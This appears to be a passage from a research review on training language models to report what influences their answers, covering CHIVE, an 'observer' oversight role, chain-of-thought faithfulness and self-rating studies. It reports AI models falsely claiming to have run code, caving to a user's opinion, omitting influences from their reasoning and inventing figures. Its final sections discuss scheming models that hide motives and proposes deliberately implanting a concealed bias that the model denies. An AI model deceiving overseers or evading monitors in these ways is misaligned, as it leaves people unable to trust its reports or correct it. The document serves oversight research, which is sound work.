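Ryd and colleagues worry that the training was too narrow. A model that had learned to sort lists was notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list, so it may never have learned the general rule. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to talk about chess, and they sometimes answered questions with moves. In Wang and colleagues' work on unnamed functions, the model's success at describing a function depended on which layers had been trained, which is another reason for caution. Learning to follow a rule clearly doesn't guarantee being able to state it, but we can infer little from these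 four tasks about what a larger model with broader training could do.

### Finding the cause of odd behaviour

When a model makes a strange mistake in a real conversation, almost anything in the prompt could be responsible. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, uses an automated search called CHIVE to look for such causes. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and has Claude Opus look through the answers for unexpected behaviour. Opus then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

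In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After Opus renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

Each edit becomes a yes-or-no training question: would this edit to the prompt change how often you do this? The right answer is yes if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved it by 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions about itself and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model also did its own investigating, so its improvement can't have come from imitating a more capable model. Other copies were trained to answer an open-ended question about why they had behaved as they did, with a report listing the causes and the experiments supporting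 them.

They then tested all of these models on planted hints, which the training had never targeted. Each hint was either a suggested answer to an exam question or the user's opinion about someone's conduct in a Reddit post. The hint had changed the model's answer in half of the cases. The table shows how often the trained models reported that the hint had mattered.

| Model and hint | Yes-or-no question, hint mattered | Yes-or-no question, hint didn't matter | Open question, hint mattered | Open question, hint didn't matter |
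|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 82% | 9% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 83% | 53% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 11% | 0% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 45% | 1% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to practically every yes-or-no question, so it has learned to distinguish cases where the hint had an effect from cases where it didn't, especially for opinions. When asked an open-ended question, it attributes its answer to the hint about equally often in both cases.

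Open-ended training had notable success only with the larger model. That model was right about the hint in 68% of cases, up from 59%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus reading the same conversations. Its yes-or-no answers also improved, but it was still very reluctant to say yes and missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had swayed it. Averaged over both kinds of hint, its yes-or-no answers were right about 64% of the time, slightly less often than its answers to the open question.

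Open explanations did poorly on new cases from CHIVE itself. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of various edits. Weaker models predicted better with the explanations, but stronger ones did worse because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The training may have encouraged this, since its example answers include experimental results, such as the exact rate of an error after a parameter is renamed. A model could hardly know such a figure without running the experiment, so it may have learned to invent plausible figures.

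### Whether an outsider predicts as well

On the yes-or-no questions, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. Each model trained on about 24,000 of these questions, but the trained models only approached or matched Claude Opus, which read the conversation without any training on the target.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and that any private knowledge would show up only later. Data this varied would take longer to learn from than a single kind of hint, which might explain why *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an own-model advantage with the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues also tried penalising changes in ordinary behaviour, with a penalty like the one essential to Guo and colleagues' introspective coupling. It kept Qwen's behaviour almost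 unchanged but didn't improve its predictions.

A later experiment seems to contradict the Llama result. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant (the role that talks to users) has done or will do. They tested how well the observer detected behaviours such as flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a case with the behaviour gets a higher rating than a case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

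That gap probably overstates the observer's advantage. Another outside model, with no observer training, scored 0.828 just from reading the conversations, so the two trained outsiders were weak baselines and the margin over a good outsider is closer to 0.08. The result also conflicts with CHIVE less than it seems to. The researchers used CHIVE-style questions only in a second stage of training, and the first stage, which used other kinds of question, was enough for a score of 0.904. Recognising what the assistant has just done may draw on shared internal information more than predicting the effect of an edit does.

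### Admitting an influence while reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this chain of thought often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to mention those influences.

Suppose a question comes with the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The model answers the question once with the remark and once without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning the model gave with the remark present and predicts its answer without the remark. If the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to be open about the influence, so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then rewards the rewritten reasoning and penalises the original, and the process repeats for several rounds.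 The reasoning must also not attribute the answer to a remark that made no difference, since that would mislead the simulator too.

This training raised the simulator's score on planted remarks by about 35 points, where the score combines detected influences with avoided false alarms. Before training, on one set of logic problems, the simulator caught 12% of the cases in which a remark changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases.

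The gains were much smaller for ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, which Hase and Potts also used. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict rather than because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on either planted remarks or ordinary variations didn't carry over to the other. Gains were also smaller for remarks against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 53% to 57% for these remarks, compared with 34% to 72% for remarks that favoured an answer.

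A chain of thought differs from a weight report because it comes before the answer and can help to produce it. In one example, gpt-oss-120b judges whether someone was wrong to eat the last doughnut after their husband had said he was saving it. The user thinks it was fine. After training, the model first argues that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and does so. The admission is accurate, but perhaps partly because writing it led the model to act on it. A report on condo weights is given in a separate conversation, so it can't affect the decisions it describes.

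Hase and Potts point out that their method also needs less information than Plunkett and colleagues' training, because the experimenters only have to observe how the answers change and don't need to know the true weights. But the simulator mostly learns whether one remark decided one answer, not how much the remark counted relative to everything else.

### Rating moods and traits

A weight should be the same before and after someone asks about it, but a passing state might not be. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found this in *Don't Ask* when they asked eight models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9.

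To compare the ratings with the models' internal activity, they built a probe for each state. For happiness, they told a model to answer neutral questions as a happy character and then as a sad one, and used the difference in its average internal activity as the probe. They then held 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, asked for ratings at every turn, and read the probes before and after each request.

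The ratings had little to do with the state before the question. Even in the cases where the two were reliably related, the probe's reading before the question accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A reading taken after the question, as the model began its answer, accounted for 13.6%. Asking about a state typically moved the probe's reading by three standard deviations, as did asking how long the previous reply had been. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later reading may partly reflect the number the model is about to give, since both come from the same step of computation.

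The ratings do depend on something inside the model, since artificially raising or lowering a probed state moved its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings often depended on the wrong state. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and larger models (up to 27 billion parameters) did no better. A report can therefore be causally connected to a model's internal states and still be mislabelled. The correlations in the weight experiments guard against this, because a model that confused ceiling height with floor area would get a low correlation.

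Questionnaires about lasting traits avoid the problem of changing moods, but they have done no better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about behaviors that differ between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same traits.

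The average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of three AI judges, so people weren't rating at random. Agreement was highest on how cautious each model was, but the models' own answers about caution correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, whereas people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models this could be chance. Models' descriptions of their own wordiness also correlated at only 0.12 with how much they wrote.

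To score well on these correlations, a model has to rate itself on the same scale as 24 other models that it knows little about. It could know that it turns down one ambiguous request in ten and still not know whether that makes it cautious compared with the others. Weight reports don't require this comparison, because Macbeth's weights only have to be right relative to one another.

A more basic problem is that the questionnaire answers depend on how the questions are asked. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking from direct statements (correlation −0.07). Self-descriptions that vary this much can't all match a model's behaviour, whatever scale the model uses.

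### Why weights may be the easy case

Naming the features in the question makes the model's task easier. When asked about ceiling height, a model has to find one number, but to explain why it misread a function, it has to pick out two parameter names from fifty lines of code. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this well, since it could often say whether a hint had mattered when the question mentioned the hint, but not when it had to explain its answer unaided. Qwen3.5-397B did about equally well both ways, so naming the cause may matter less for larger models.

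Partial knowledge is also more useful for predicting decisions based on a weighted sum than those based on a rule made of steps. Somebody who knows four of Macbeth's five weights will predict most of his choices, and rough values are often good enough. But anyone who leaves out the subtraction step in the table task will nearly always name the wrong colour.

Influences in real prompts don't always add up either. The full report on Gemma's mistake gives its error rate for four versions of the function:

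| Parameter names | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Two neutral names | about 3% |
| "max" and a neutral name | about 7% |
| "min" and a neutral name | about 17% |
| "max" and "min" | about 87% |

Alone, the name "max" raises the error rate by 4 percentage points and "min" raises it by 14, so adding both effects to the baseline predicts an error rate of 21% when the names appear together. Adding the effects on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, predicts about 33%. The actual rate is 87%, because the names matter mainly as a pair. A model that reported a separate weight for each name, however carefully, would miss most of the effect.

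Reports of these influences are also harder to check than reports of simple weights. Fifty one-letter answers are enough to estimate a character's weights fairly well, but CHIVE's investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 in fees for Claude Opus. Even then, Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. *Introspection Adapters* describes this shortage of correct answers as the main obstacle to scaling up introspection training. It addresses the problem by implanting known behaviours, much as Plunkett and colleagues did with random weights.

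Both approaches rely on training with checkable answers to generalize to questions that nobody can check. The transfer from instilled to native weights is a weak test of this, because the model still had to rate five named features. CHIVE's transfer to hints is a broader test, but the successful version kept the same yes-or-no format. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can rerun the model with an edited prompt doesn't need those yes-or-no answers. Answers to the open-ended question would be far more useful, but the training has worked least reliably there.

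### Ability and willingness

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report what influences them, not whether they do so of their own accord. They hope introspection training may also help produce models that disclose dangerous influences on their choices, such as a motive to seek power. Such models would have to be willing to report these influences as well as able to.

Introspection training can make a model better at describing itself, but it gives little reason to expect that the model will be willing to do so honestly. A model that hid a motive and wanted to seem honest would gain nothing by lying about Macbeth's preferences about ceilings. It could learn the fifty correct reports as easily as an honest model and do just as well on the other fifty characters, while still denying the motive. Ryd and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that their models aren't scheming,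 meaning that they aren't deliberately deceiving anyone.

Ordinary models already leave out influences they could mention. When Hase and Potts described their test to Qwen3-235B, its reasoning revealed the influence of planted remarks noticeably better, so at least some of its earlier omissions weren't due to a lack of information. Training added another 25 points.

The observer experiment separates the two more directly. In one conversation, the assistant claimed to have run code that it hadn't run, and stuck to the claim when the user asked about it. The observer, which uses the same network, correctly identified the claim as false. The observer has a separate role so that it can be rewarded only for accuracy, while the assistant also has to be helpful and agreeable. Training the assistant itself in the same way worked slightly less well (0.877 against 0.907).

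Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. The AUROC of its answers to direct questions about its own conduct rose from 0.776 to 0.892. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* offers several possible reasons, including that the skill spread from one role to the other and that the assistant's behaviour became easier to recognise. But if honesty can spread between two roles in one network, deception might too. The researchers haven't tested the observer on models with hidden objectives, and they advise against using its reports to train the assistant, which might then learn to evade it.

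Attribute weights would be useful for studying concealment because the experimenters know the true weights. They could fine-tune a model to favour condos from one particular developer when choosing on Macbeth's behalf, and to deny this when asked. They would then give it introspection training on the other characters, for whom it has not been trained to conceal anything. If its reports on Jason Bourne's vacuum cleaners became more accurate while it still denied favouring the developer, the training would have improved its ability to report its weights but not its willingness to do so.
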